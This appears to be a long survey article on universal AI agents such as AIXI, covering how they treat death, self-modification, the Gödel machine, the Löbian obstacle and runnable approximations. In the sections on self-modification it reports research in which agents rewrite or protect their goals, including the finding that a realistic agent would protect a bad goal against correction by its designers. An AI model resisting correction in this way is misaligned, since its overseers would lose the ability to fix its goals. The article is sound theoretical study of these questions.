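Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that already knows its environment and has non-negative rewards avoids any action that means certain, immediate death, provided it can still get some reward by staying alive. They also proved that with negative rewards, such an agent takes such an action whenever one is available. AIXI-tl requires non-negative rewards, so on this account death is its worst possible outcome.

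Martin and colleagues suggested that a designer might use negative rewards as a safety device. These would make the agent seek death, so it would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They acknowledged that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

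### Why survival makes AIXI overconfident

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, and its survival can mislead it about the danger. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that differ only in that one kills it with a probability of 10% per cycle and the other never does. Each time it survives a cycle, the dangerous world's weight relative to the safe one falls by 10%. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous world, and the agent cannot learn from that. After 50 cycles, the dangerous world has only about 0.5% of the combined weight, even if it is the true one.

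Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle tends to zero for the actions it actually takes, even if the true chance does not. The estimate falls as AIXI survives more risks.

AIXI can still believe that some actions are dangerous. In their example, one action is harmless and another takes the agent over a cliff. If AIXI starts out cautious enough never to jump, it gets no new evidence about jumping, so it continues to believe that the cliff might kill it. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. Its caution about anvils could therefore last indefinitely, but it would have to come from the universal prior or from evidence about similar dangers.

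### Ignorance instead of death

A program may stop producing output for reasons unrelated to the agent's death, such as getting stuck in a long calculation. In their 2025 paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that they knew of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They proposed that it could equally mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know how this probability is divided among the possible futures.

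To choose an action, the agent needs a rule for dealing with this ignorance, and the paper studied a pessimistic one that assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. If the lowest reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the result is the same as treating the missing probability as death. Otherwise, the two readings differ. In the table above, with rewards from −1 to 0, the agent would value the end of its predictions at 10 × (−1) = −10. Living is worth −4, so it would choose to live. Under this rule, subtracting 1 from every reward no longer changes its choice.

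The ignorance reading can also make an agent take more risks. One world in the paper offers a reward of 1 for a safe action and 2 for a perilous one, but after the perilous action there is a 50% chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by one half, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before it. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If stopping means death, always choosing the perilous action is worth only 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the agent knows that every reward from then on would be at least 1, which adds another 2/3. The perilous policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

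The pessimistic rule has a computational advantage because, for suitable goals, a computer can approach the resulting values from below. This matters for AIXI-tl, whose candidates establish their estimates in the same way. But Wyeth and Hutter did not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and they left open whether some way of redistributing the missing probability would be better. Under either reading, AIXI needs a reason to connect the missing probability with an anvil.

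### Learning from harmless brain surgery

The later reply to Yudkowsky also proposes a way for AIXI to get evidence about its hardware. Suppose engineers interfere with the robot's processor without destroying it, so that AIXI selects "left" but the robot goes right. Under the usual definition, the history records that the agent went right. AIXI then continues as if it were playing a video game and a clumsy friend had briefly taken the controller. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the rules of the game, and similarly AIXI learns nothing about its processor from the interference.

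In each cycle, the modified agent works out what it would have chosen in every earlier cycle, given the percepts it received, and puts those choices in its history. The history now contains "left" followed by a picture of the robot going right. AIXI must attribute the mismatch to the world, and the simplest explanation is that physical interference with a certain object changes the effects of its choices. It could then infer that an anvil would interfere permanently and might end its rewards.

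A theorem supports part of this argument by showing that, if the interference is computable, the modified agent produces the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as ordinary AIXI would in a world with the interference built in. The step from harmless surgery to a falling anvil is still informal, and it depends on engineers carrying out the surgery before they give the robot powerful motors and on a good enough approximation of AIXI. Fox's forum entry *Anvil Problem* now mentions that such a redefinition may solve the problem in practice. The modified AIXI learns that damage to its processor can prevent its choices from having their usual effects, but it still does not believe that the processor makes those choices.

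### Agents that their environment computes

In 2012 Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the boundary between agent and environment from the definition instead of teaching the agent to work around it. In the first of two steps, they made the agent's code and memory part of the environment. In each cycle, the agent proposes an action and a new version of its own program, and the environment returns the program that will run next, which may be the proposed version, a damaged one or something unrelated. An external device with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's code.

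The second step removes that device too, so that the environment computes the agent. The best agent is then the initial program π<sub>1</sub> that maximises the value *V*:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here ρ is the best available description of the world, π<sub>t</sub> is whatever the world has turned the agent into by cycle *t*, *u* is a utility function, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the importance of cycle *t*. The initial program, π<sub>1</sub>, may not exceed a fixed length. This equation maximises only once, at the start, whereas AIXI's maximises at every cycle. After that the world runs by its own rules. In this sense the programmers who write π<sub>1</sub> make the only real choice, and they are part of the world too.

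Orseau and Ring illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the square, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it might have to detect and dodge gliders. The agent is mortal in the ordinary sense, and its definition needs no missing probability. It can be hard to say where such an agent ends, since its heart may drift away from the original cells.

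Because the equation is so general, it gives no method for reasoning or learning. Under it, programmers should choose the best program for the world they live in, but Orseau and Ring acknowledged that people know far too little about ρ to solve it. No agent can do well in every world either, because for any program there is a world that rewards every program except that one. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* says the framework appears to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but expresses doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

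### Treating its own actions as data

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let its hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but apparently nobody analysed it in detail until Wyeth and Hutter published *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* in April 2025. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats the whole sequence of actions and percepts as if it came from Solomonoff's universal distribution. It still chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but it also regards each action as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

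The difference lies in how the agent updates the weight of a hypothesis ν, which starts at *w*<sub>ν</sub>:

$$\text{AIXI:}\;\; w_\nu \times \nu(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}) \qquad\quad \text{Joint AIXI:}\;\; w_\nu \times \nu(\text{actions and percepts})$$

Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and predict the percepts equally well, but one assigns each of the agent's last ten actions a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns each 0.5. AIXI still gives them equal weight. Joint AIXI favors the first by a factor of 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 357. Because it treats its own actions as evidence, Joint AIXI is a form of evidential decision theory.

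AIXI may have no hypothesis that can predict its own actions, because its choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. Joint AIXI has the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about what the sequence of actions would look like, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions to mislead the agent's predictions.

In their very simple test world, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its percept. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever the actions are. If the copying program is 10 bits long, AIXI always gives the full sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024, which limits its total error. For joint AIXI, the corresponding probability falls to zero on some sequence of actions, and its predictions never settle permanently on the copying rule. The proof uses a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore,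 Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who showed that Solomonoff's method can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence copies the one before it.

The cause is again missing probability. Solomonoff normalisation divides the probability of each possible next symbol by their total, so they add up to one. With this change, the agent does learn to predict the copying world and any other deterministic world that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. So the original agent cannot keep giving a large probability to the wrong digit. For example, it might give 0.7 to the right digit, 0.0001 to the wrong one, and leave almost 0.3 for no percept. Dividing by the total raises the right digit to more than 0.999. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI in this case keeps expecting to die, but never does.

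The theorem shows that joint AIXI's predictions can fail for some sequences of actions, all of which must be uncomputable. It does not show that joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence or behave badly in an ordinary world. The positive result covers only worlds without randomness. The paper describes an extension to random worlds as unlikely but leaves the question open.

The paper also describes a compromise in which hypotheses may predict the agent's actions but gain or lose weight only by how well they predict percepts. The resulting mixture gives any sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's does, up to a constant factor, so it avoids the failure in the copying world. For embedding, Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses can include the agent itself, so it does not need to treat its own actions as if an adversary chose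 them. But that agent still has unlimited computing power, and they considered it unclear how it would treat the prospect of improving itself.

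## Can an agent of this kind rewrite its own program?

AIXI cannot plan a change to its own program, because its equation assumes that the same maximisation will choose every later action. AIXI-tl can switch between the programs it runs, but the procedure for choosing among them is fixed. Researchers have defined other agents that can rewrite all of their code, but these agents have to judge a rewrite before making it. If such an agent requires proof, a theorem of logic prevents it from showing in general that even an exact copy of itself would be trustworthy.

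### Why the equation leaves no room for a rewrite

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* states that AIXI believes its policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". If an available action replaces the robot's software with a program that always turns left, AIXI values that action as though it would still choose the best move in every later cycle. The replacement therefore appears harmless to AIXI unless its world programs predict a loss for some other reason. By the same reasoning, AIXI would give up no reward to protect its code from damage.

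Some world programs come close to describing a rewrite. In a 2014 forum discussion, one participant pointed out that a world program can ignore the agent's actions from a certain cycle onwards and let a second program, the successor, control the motors. AIXI could then value a rewrite by the reward the successor would receive. But the successor has to be computable, so it can't be AIXI itself. AIXI also has no direct evidence about rewrites until it has made one, and a bad first rewrite may be irreversible.

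AIXI-tl changes its behavior more freely, since its candidate programs can revise their own methods between cycles. But it cannot change the procedure that runs them, so it runs every admitted candidate in every cycle, even when the task is trivial.

### Soares's robot game

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it hardly needs to become more intelligent. Soares argued in 2014 that an agent may need to change its code for other reasons, and designed two games to show this.

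The first takes place in a simulated grid where small computers control robots and the robots can inspect each other's memory. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with an item worth $1, and a second robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with an item worth $100. After five steps, Rob scores the value of everything robots in the left cell are holding. Omega will swap items only if Rob has visibly committed itself to the swap.

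Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXI-tl, so it looks only at the first eight slots of Rob's memory. Those slots must contain a short program, in a prescribed form, that will drop Rob's item at the right moment. To win, Rob has to do five things, each taking one step: move right, load this program, drop its item while Omega drops the other one, pick up Omega's item, and go home.

Soares then supposed that AIXI-tl runs on Rob's computer and plays the game repeatedly, keeping Rob's memory between games. AIXI-tl controls only the slot that holds Rob's next action, so its own program stays unchanged. It can therefore never satisfy Omega, however large it is and however long it trains, although a short program written for this game wins every time.

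In the second game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but working out how to exploit it takes a long calculation that heats Rob's computer. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperative Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1. A suspicious Omega defects whenever it detects heat, which doesn't require reading any code, so Rob should cooperate without doing the calculation. AIXI-tl cannot suspend its calculations for even a few cycles, so its computer heats up, Omega defects, and AIXI-tl gets 1.

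### Whether the games are fair

One commenter objected that humans would lose too, since nobody can turn their brain into a fixed list of commands or stop it from giving off heat. The commenter wanted an argument about what AIXI-tl is intelligent enough to choose, rather than what it can physically do. Soares replied that an ideal agent should still win. Another participant thought a person could at least sit in a bath of ice water or take a sedative.

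The objection is a good one if the games are meant to show that AIXI-tl reasons worse than people. But Soares wanted to show that AIXI-tl is not the best possible agent within its limits once it has a body, and a short program that beats it is enough for that. Hutter's theorem still holds, because it compares programs by their provable reward estimates and assumes that running them has no side effects.

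The obvious way to let AIXI-tl rewrite itself is to connect its output to its source code. Soares replied that this would produce a different agent. After the first step it would be running whatever it had written, with no guarantee that the new program would still learn about its environment. Another commenter expected the agent to replace itself almost immediately with something useless, and noted that the winning program succeeds because its author knew the rules.

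A third commenter proposed a safer way to connect AIXI-tl to the robot. The robot saves a backup of AIXI-tl, runs AIXI-tl's output as a program until it stops, and then restores the backup. For AIXI-tl, writing a program is an action like any other. This setup could plausibly win the first game, since Omega inspects only eight slots and the backup can be stored elsewhere. It shows that Soares's result depends on how the designers connect AIXI-tl to the robot. But AIXI-tl still wouldn't model its own dependence on the backup, and a stricter Omega could demand the backup's space too.

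### Would a self-modifying agent keep its goals?

An agent with access to its code might also change its goals. In 2011 Orseau and Ring studied agents modeled on AIXI that output an action and their own next program in every cycle. The environment could read this program but not change it. In the companion paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write to it.

Orseau and Ring tested the agents with an offer called the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment promises an agent the best possible results forever if it turns itself into a program that always takes the same action. A reward maximiser that believes the offer will accept, since no intelligent behavior could earn more. They concluded that goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents would accept too, but could not determine whether an agent that seeks correct predictions would. An agent whose only goal was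 to preserve its original code would refuse.

Accepting is not a mistake by the agent's own standard, because it really does get the reward. A different danger is that an agent might swap its goal for an easier one and then fail at the original. In 2016 Everitt, Hutter and colleagues showed that this depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They distinguished three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the goal it will have by then.
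- An ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes that a rewrite won't affect its later choices.
- A realistic agent uses its present goal and predicts how its rewritten self would actually behave.

If a chess program that wins 60% of its games rewrote its goal so that every position counted as a win, it would play carelessly and always lose.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
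|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0 | Keeps it |

AIXI's equation makes it an ignorant agent. It has no motive to corrupt its goal, but it might do so by accident or for any small reward that came with the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only modifications that are harmless as judged by its present goal, assuming it chooses perfectly. Such an agent would protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one, so a designer who had made a mistake could not count on its help in correcting it.

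### The Gödel machine

A realistic agent has to know what a rewrite would do. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed an agent that settles this by proof. Its initial software has two parts. One deals with the environment by any ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs about the whole machine, itself included. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the possible environments, the rewards and the cost of computing. It rewrites itself when it has proved a statement of this form:

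$$u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\bigr] \;>\; u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the complete state of the machine at time *t*<sub>1</sub>, *Env* is the state of the environment, and *u* is the machine's expected reward over its remaining lifetime. Setting the switch bit to 1 hands control to a particular new program, while leaving it at 0 keeps the old program, which goes on looking for alternatives. The inequality means that switching at *t*<sub>1</sub> is better than waiting.

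Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite made in this way is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite worth 10 extra units of reward, but would find another worth 50 a minute later if it kept searching. The right-hand side of the inequality already includes the second rewrite, so the inequality is false for the first one and the machine keeps searching. The same rule applies to its goals, which it may change only if the new ones are provably better when judged by the old ones. It may delete its proof searcher in an environment where the best strategy is to repeat one simple action forever, much like an agent that accepts the Simpleton Gambit.

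This high standard makes the first rewrite harder to achieve, since it has to be better than continuing to search for others. A commenter on the forum post *AI reflection problem* asked whether the machine would ever rewrite itself. It would in easy cases, such as an environment with a lever that gives the maximum reward. In harder cases, the best strategy might be uncomputable or the machine might not be able to find the proof, and the commenter found no convincing reason in Schmidhuber's work for the search to ever end. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that in some environments it can never prove any.

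### How its proof search differs from AIXI-tl's

AIXI-tl and the Gödel machine both refuse to act on unproved claims about reward, but they ask for different proofs and look for them differently:

| | AIXI-tl | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| What it must prove | A candidate never overestimates its reward, after any history | Switching now is better than continuing |
| When it searches | Once, before its first action | Alongside its actions |
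| How it searches | Checks every string up to a maximum length | Runs programs that write proofs |
| Whether the cost of searching counts | No | Yes |
| Whether the prover can change | No | Yes, after a proof |

A comparison is often easier to prove than an estimate. For example, the machine may be able to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the small delay without working out how much reward it expects either way.

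Using a program to write proofs also saves time when a long proof has a regular structure. A 1,000-bit proof might take AIXI-tl up to about 2<sup>1000</sup> attempts. If a 50-bit program can write the same proof, the Gödel machine's search needs roughly 2<sup>50</sup> times as many steps as that program takes. That factor is still large, about 10<sup>15</sup>, but the machine may later find a better way to search.

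Schmidhuber noted that the Gödel machine could use AIXI-tl as its initial method of acting. In an environment where pressing a lever brings reward, AIXI-tl would earn nothing during its enormous setup phase. With suitable axioms, the Gödel machine could quickly prove that it should interrupt the setup and press the lever.

### Yudkowsky's worry about reflectivity

In October 2004 Yudkowsky raised a difficulty with this design on the AGI list. To replace its proof checker, the Gödel machine would apparently have to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true. No consistent system of this kind can prove this even about its own theorems.

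Goertzel suggested that the machine needed to prove only that if the new checker accepts a statement, either the statement is true or the old checker would have accepted it. Dai similarly argued that the purpose of a new theorem prover is speed, so the machine only has to show that the new one proves exactly the same theorems as the old one.

Yudkowsky replied that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If a machine keeps pressing a button that gives it an electric shock, doubling its speed doubles the shocks. The machine can count a faster checker as progress only if it assumes that its present checker works. He thought the checker could have a separate test, which would require only that a new checker accept nothing the old one would reject. But then the machine would no longer judge every part of itself by expected reward, and some parts would have to stay fixed. That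 would weaken Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can rewrite everything.

Dai thought a careful choice of axioms would achieve the same result without changing the design. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this, and knew of no formal theory for proving that an imperfect shortcut would probably increase expected utility. Dai also pointed out that the axioms might contain mistakes the AI could never fix, such as a carelessly defined goal. He called this a problem inherited from AIXI.

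Other participants doubted that an AI should demand proof. Michael Roy Ames observed that people change their minds while some doubt remains, and test new ideas against the world. Goertzel said that a system that tolerates contradictions could move beyond its first axioms, though at an obvious risk. Yudkowsky had used the Gödel machine only to illustrate a more general problem. He wanted an AI that could reconsider its standards of reasoning, for instance by weighing classical mathematics against a stricter alternative.

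### The Löbian obstacle

The logical core of the problem is Löb's theorem, which also makes it possible for two FairBots to cooperate. If a system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Here the theorem causes trouble, as these steps show:

1. An agent builds a successor only if it can prove, in a system of logic T, that the successor's actions will be safe.
2. The successor follows the same rule. It acts only after proving in T that its action is safe.
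3. The agent can't list the successor's actions in advance, so it tries to prove a general statement: for every action, if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this about an action, T also proves that the action is safe.
5. A system that proved the general statement would therefore prove that every action is safe, including poisoning a reservoir. Its proofs of safety would be worthless.

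The agent can still check any particular proof the successor shows it, but it can't vouch in advance for all the proofs the successor might find. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz applied the same theorem to any mind whose beliefs a computer could list. If those beliefs are consistent with basic arithmetic, they can't imply "if my beliefs imply A, then A is true" unless they already imply A.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle in the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent tiles if it approves successors much like itself, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page describes the question as how the first agent can trust all later ones to keep its goals.

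Added assumptions allow only a limited number of rewrites. A system that assumes T is reliable can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor cannot approve another one that uses T. If an agent starts with a stack of ten such assumptions, it can approve a line of ten successors, each with one assumption fewer than the last. The tenth has none left and cannot approve another successor that uses T.

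Dai's remedy avoids the theorem when the agent only replaces its prover with a faster equivalent. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* argued that this was insufficient, because the agent could copy its prover but not the decision rule that allowed it to do so. Another noted that, oddly, the Gödel machine might rewrite itself into a certain agent, because it compares the new design directly with the old one, but not build the same agent as a separate machine.

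AIXI-tl builds no successors, but the obstacle also arises when a candidate program checks its own estimates by proof. To accept such a candidate, AIXI-tl must prove that the candidate's proofs are reliable. If both use the formal system T and the candidate's proofs can be of any length, AIXI-tl would have to prove in T that T never supports an impossible estimate, and therefore that T is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The candidate can avoid the problem by using a weaker system that T can prove reliable. A single weaker system is enough because the candidate doesn't have to approve other programs.

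### Too much trust and too little

An agent can also trust its successors too much. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that, like the Gödel machine, approve a rewrite only after proving it safe. Suppose such an agent must eventually press a button, on any day it likes. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone today, tomorrow's version will do the same only after proving that somebody will press it later. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will be pressed and does nothing. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. With too little trust, the agent can't justify even a plainly harmless rewrite. Under certain assumptions about the outside world, Fallenstein and Soares showed that their agent could justify small changes that left most of its design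 intact.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 forum post, describes another approach, which gives up certainty. It presents Paul Christiano's idea of a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Given the sentence "The system assigns this sentence a probability below 30%," the system assigns it almost exactly 30% and remains uncertain whether the true figure is slightly above or below that. It can still be certain that the figure is over 29.99%. A theorem guarantees that a consistent assignment of this kind exists but gives no way to compute it, and the post did not show that the approach would make self-modification safe.

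*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not prove that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything.

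Decision theory matters here because some agents have good reason to change theirs. Suppose an agent that uses causal decision theory learns that tomorrow someone will copy it and have the two copies play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Its choice today determines how both copies will play, so it rewrites itself to cooperate, and its decision theory does not tile. An updateless agent would already have chosen the cooperative policy. Demski still treats the general problem as open in *seeking collaborators*, a call for research help. An agent that reasons with probabilities also gives up the guarantee that proof was supposed to provide, since it may approve a successor that turns out badly.

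Designers might also avoid the problem by leaving part of the agent fixed. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* proposed a permanent program M that searches for proofs and an acting program O that M can replace with a provably better one. M can't speed itself up. But if a self-modifying machine would need a century to find its first rewrite, M could spend that century finding an O that modifies itself, which would keep most of the benefit of self-modification. This design resembles AIXI-tl, whose fixed procedure selects programs of any kind. Both designs treat programs as if they run outside the world, so an O that controls mining machinery could dig up the computer that M runs on.

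## Has anyone run a working approximation of AIXI?

Researchers have run computable approximations of AIXI since 2010, mostly on small games and mazes. None of these programs is AIXI-tl, which needs far too much computation to run. The working agents need less because they don't search for proofs, they predict with a narrow class of models, and they either sample possible futures or skip planning. They learn simple games well, but their tests do not address the safety objections.

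| Agent | What it predicts | How it chooses an action | What has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI-tl | Each candidate policy estimates its own reward | Obeys the highest proved estimate | Nothing |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | The next percept | Searches a sample of futures | The agent itself |
| Self-AIXI | The next percept and its own next action | Takes the best next action, assuming it will then behave as predicted | A hybrid that still searches futures |
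| AIQI | The total reward that will follow each action | Takes the action with the highest prediction, with occasional random moves | A simplified version |

### Predicting with context trees

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced both of the computationally demanding parts of AIXI's equation. They used context tree weighting, an efficient method for predicting bits, instead of the sum over all programs, and Monte Carlo tree search, familiar from computer Go, instead of exhaustive planning. The resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, limits its hypotheses about the world, so it is closer to environment-bounded AIXI than to AIXI-tl. Hutter had rejected environment-bounded AIXI largely because it examines every future, which MC-AIXI-CTW avoids by sampling.

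MC-AIXI-CTW turns its percepts into bits and predicts them one at a time. Each hypothesis is a rule, drawn as a tree, that specifies which recent bits to use in predicting the next one. For example, a rule might use no earlier bits, or it might use the last bit and, if that was 0, also the bit before it. For each case that a rule distinguishes, the agent counts the zeros and ones that have followed. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it predicts a 1 with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). More complicated rules start with less weight, as in the universal prior.

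Suppose there are only two rules, with equal weight. The first predicts the next bit from how often 0 and 1 have occurred, and the second from how often each has followed the most recent bit. The agent starts from a 0 and then sees 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. After the starting bit, 0 and 1 have each occurred three times, so the first rule predicts a 1 with probability 0.5. A 1 has followed a 0 three times out of three, so the second rule predicts a 1 with probability 3.5/4 = 0.875. The second rule also gave the whole sequence 20 times as much probability as the first, so it now has about 95% of the weight. The combined probability of a 1 is about 0.86.

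There are 677 rules that look back at most four bits, and about 210 billion that look back at most six. MC-AIXI-CTW looked back as far as 96. It could do this because context tree weighting averages over all the rules without listing them. At each point *n* in the tree it calculates

$$P_n = \tfrac12 K_n + \tfrac12 P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

where *K*<sub>n</sub> is the probability that the counts at *n* give to the data, and the product is the result of looking one bit further back. The work for each new bit grows only in proportion to how far back the agent looks.

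Actions are part of the past that the trees look at, but the agent does not predict them. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore keeps AIXI's Cartesian boundary.

### Planning with a sample of futures

To choose an action, the agent plays out hundreds or thousands of imaginary futures. It draws each percept at random from the trees' predictions and adds up the reward as far as its horizon. At every point it has visited before, it picks the action with the highest value of

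$$\bar V(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T(a)}}$$

The first term is the action's average reward so far, scaled to between 0 and 1. The second term favors actions the agent has seldom tried. *T* is the number of times the agent has visited this point, *T*(*a*) is the number of times it tried action *a* there, and *C* sets how much it experiments. Beyond the points it has visited, the agent chooses actions at random. With enough simulated futures, the averages converge on the values that exhaustive planning would give for the same model.

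In a version of Pac-Man, Veness and colleagues' agent looked four moves ahead, with four possible actions and a 24-bit percept at each move. An exhaustive search would have covered 2<sup>104</sup> futures, about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>, but the agent examined between 500 and 5,000.

### What MC-AIXI-CTW learned to play

The agent had to learn each task without being given the rules. It first gathered experience, partly by acting at random, and then played 5,000 cycles without random moves. The table gives the resources it needed for near-optimal play on six of the tasks.

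| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

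In the tiger task, one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Finding the gold earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. Listening brings a penalty of 1 and locates the tiger correctly only 85% of the time. If the agent has listened once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it has listened twice and the results agree, the expected reward is about 6.7. The agent had to discover that it should listen more than once despite the penalty.

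In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, MC-AIXI-CTW played against an opponent using an equilibrium strategy. No player can average more than 1/18 (about 0.056) per round against that strategy, and the agent reached that average only after five million rounds. In tic-tac-toe, a win earned 2 and took at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move. The agent came close, but its opponent moved at random.

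Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other general learners on the eight smaller tasks. U-Tree groups histories into states according to the rewards that follow them, and Active-LZ predicts using a data-compression method. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and could not play tic-tac-toe in reasonable time because it lists every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most tasks but was too slow for long runs.

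Pac-Man was the hardest test, with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent sensed only adjacent walls, nearby food, and ghosts in its line of sight. Over about 250,000 cycles, it learned to avoid walls, find food, and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors.

### What limited it

The agent can predict only patterns that depend on a limited stretch of recent bits. Veness and colleagues thought it could not realistically be expected to handle real images or sound. Their performance guarantees cover worlds whose rules stay fixed and where the next percept depends on a limited number of recent cycles. The guarantee of near-optimal reward also requires that no mistake be permanent, so it does not cover a world where the agent can destroy itself by dropping an anvil on its own hardware.

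The agent also couldn't decide for itself when to explore, as AIXI does. It looked between 2 and 12 moves ahead, too few for its calculations to capture most of the benefits of exploring. The designers therefore made it choose actions at random with a probability that started between 90% and 99.99% and fell slowly. In Pac-Man, the probability was still about 37% after 100,000 cycles.

Experiments of this kind remained rare. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter wrote in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) that AIXI and its relatives had many optimality proofs but still lacked empirical work.

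### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans from scratch in every cycle. MuZero, which learned Go, chess and Atari games, instead trains a neural network to predict the good moves its search finds, so that later searches start from better guesses. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent that relies on predicting its own actions instead of on extended planning.

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of worlds, ξ, and adds a mixture of policies, ζ, as hypotheses about its own behavior. Whenever it acts, the policies that predicted the action gain weight. It chooses

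$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(\text{history}, a)$$

where *Q* is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle, whereas Self-AIXI maximises over the next action alone.

Suppose Self-AIXI can take a reward of 1 now or enter a room where working earns 3 and idling earns 0. If it expects to work with a probability of only 0.2, it values the room at 0.6 and takes the immediate reward. AIXI would enter the room and work. Self-AIXI would also work once inside, but if it never enters, it may never find this out.

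Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which is a form of the grain-of-truth condition. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its shortfall from the best possible reward is not much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. The room violates the second assumption. Catt and colleagues conjectured that only exotic cases would.

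Kim and Lee consider the assumption unjustified and replace it with occasional random actions. The agent then sometimes enters the room, works there, and learns to expect this of itself. They prove that the agent eventually comes within a margin of the best possible reward, and that the margin depends on how often it acts at random. The agent still needs a grain of truth, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI to supply one.

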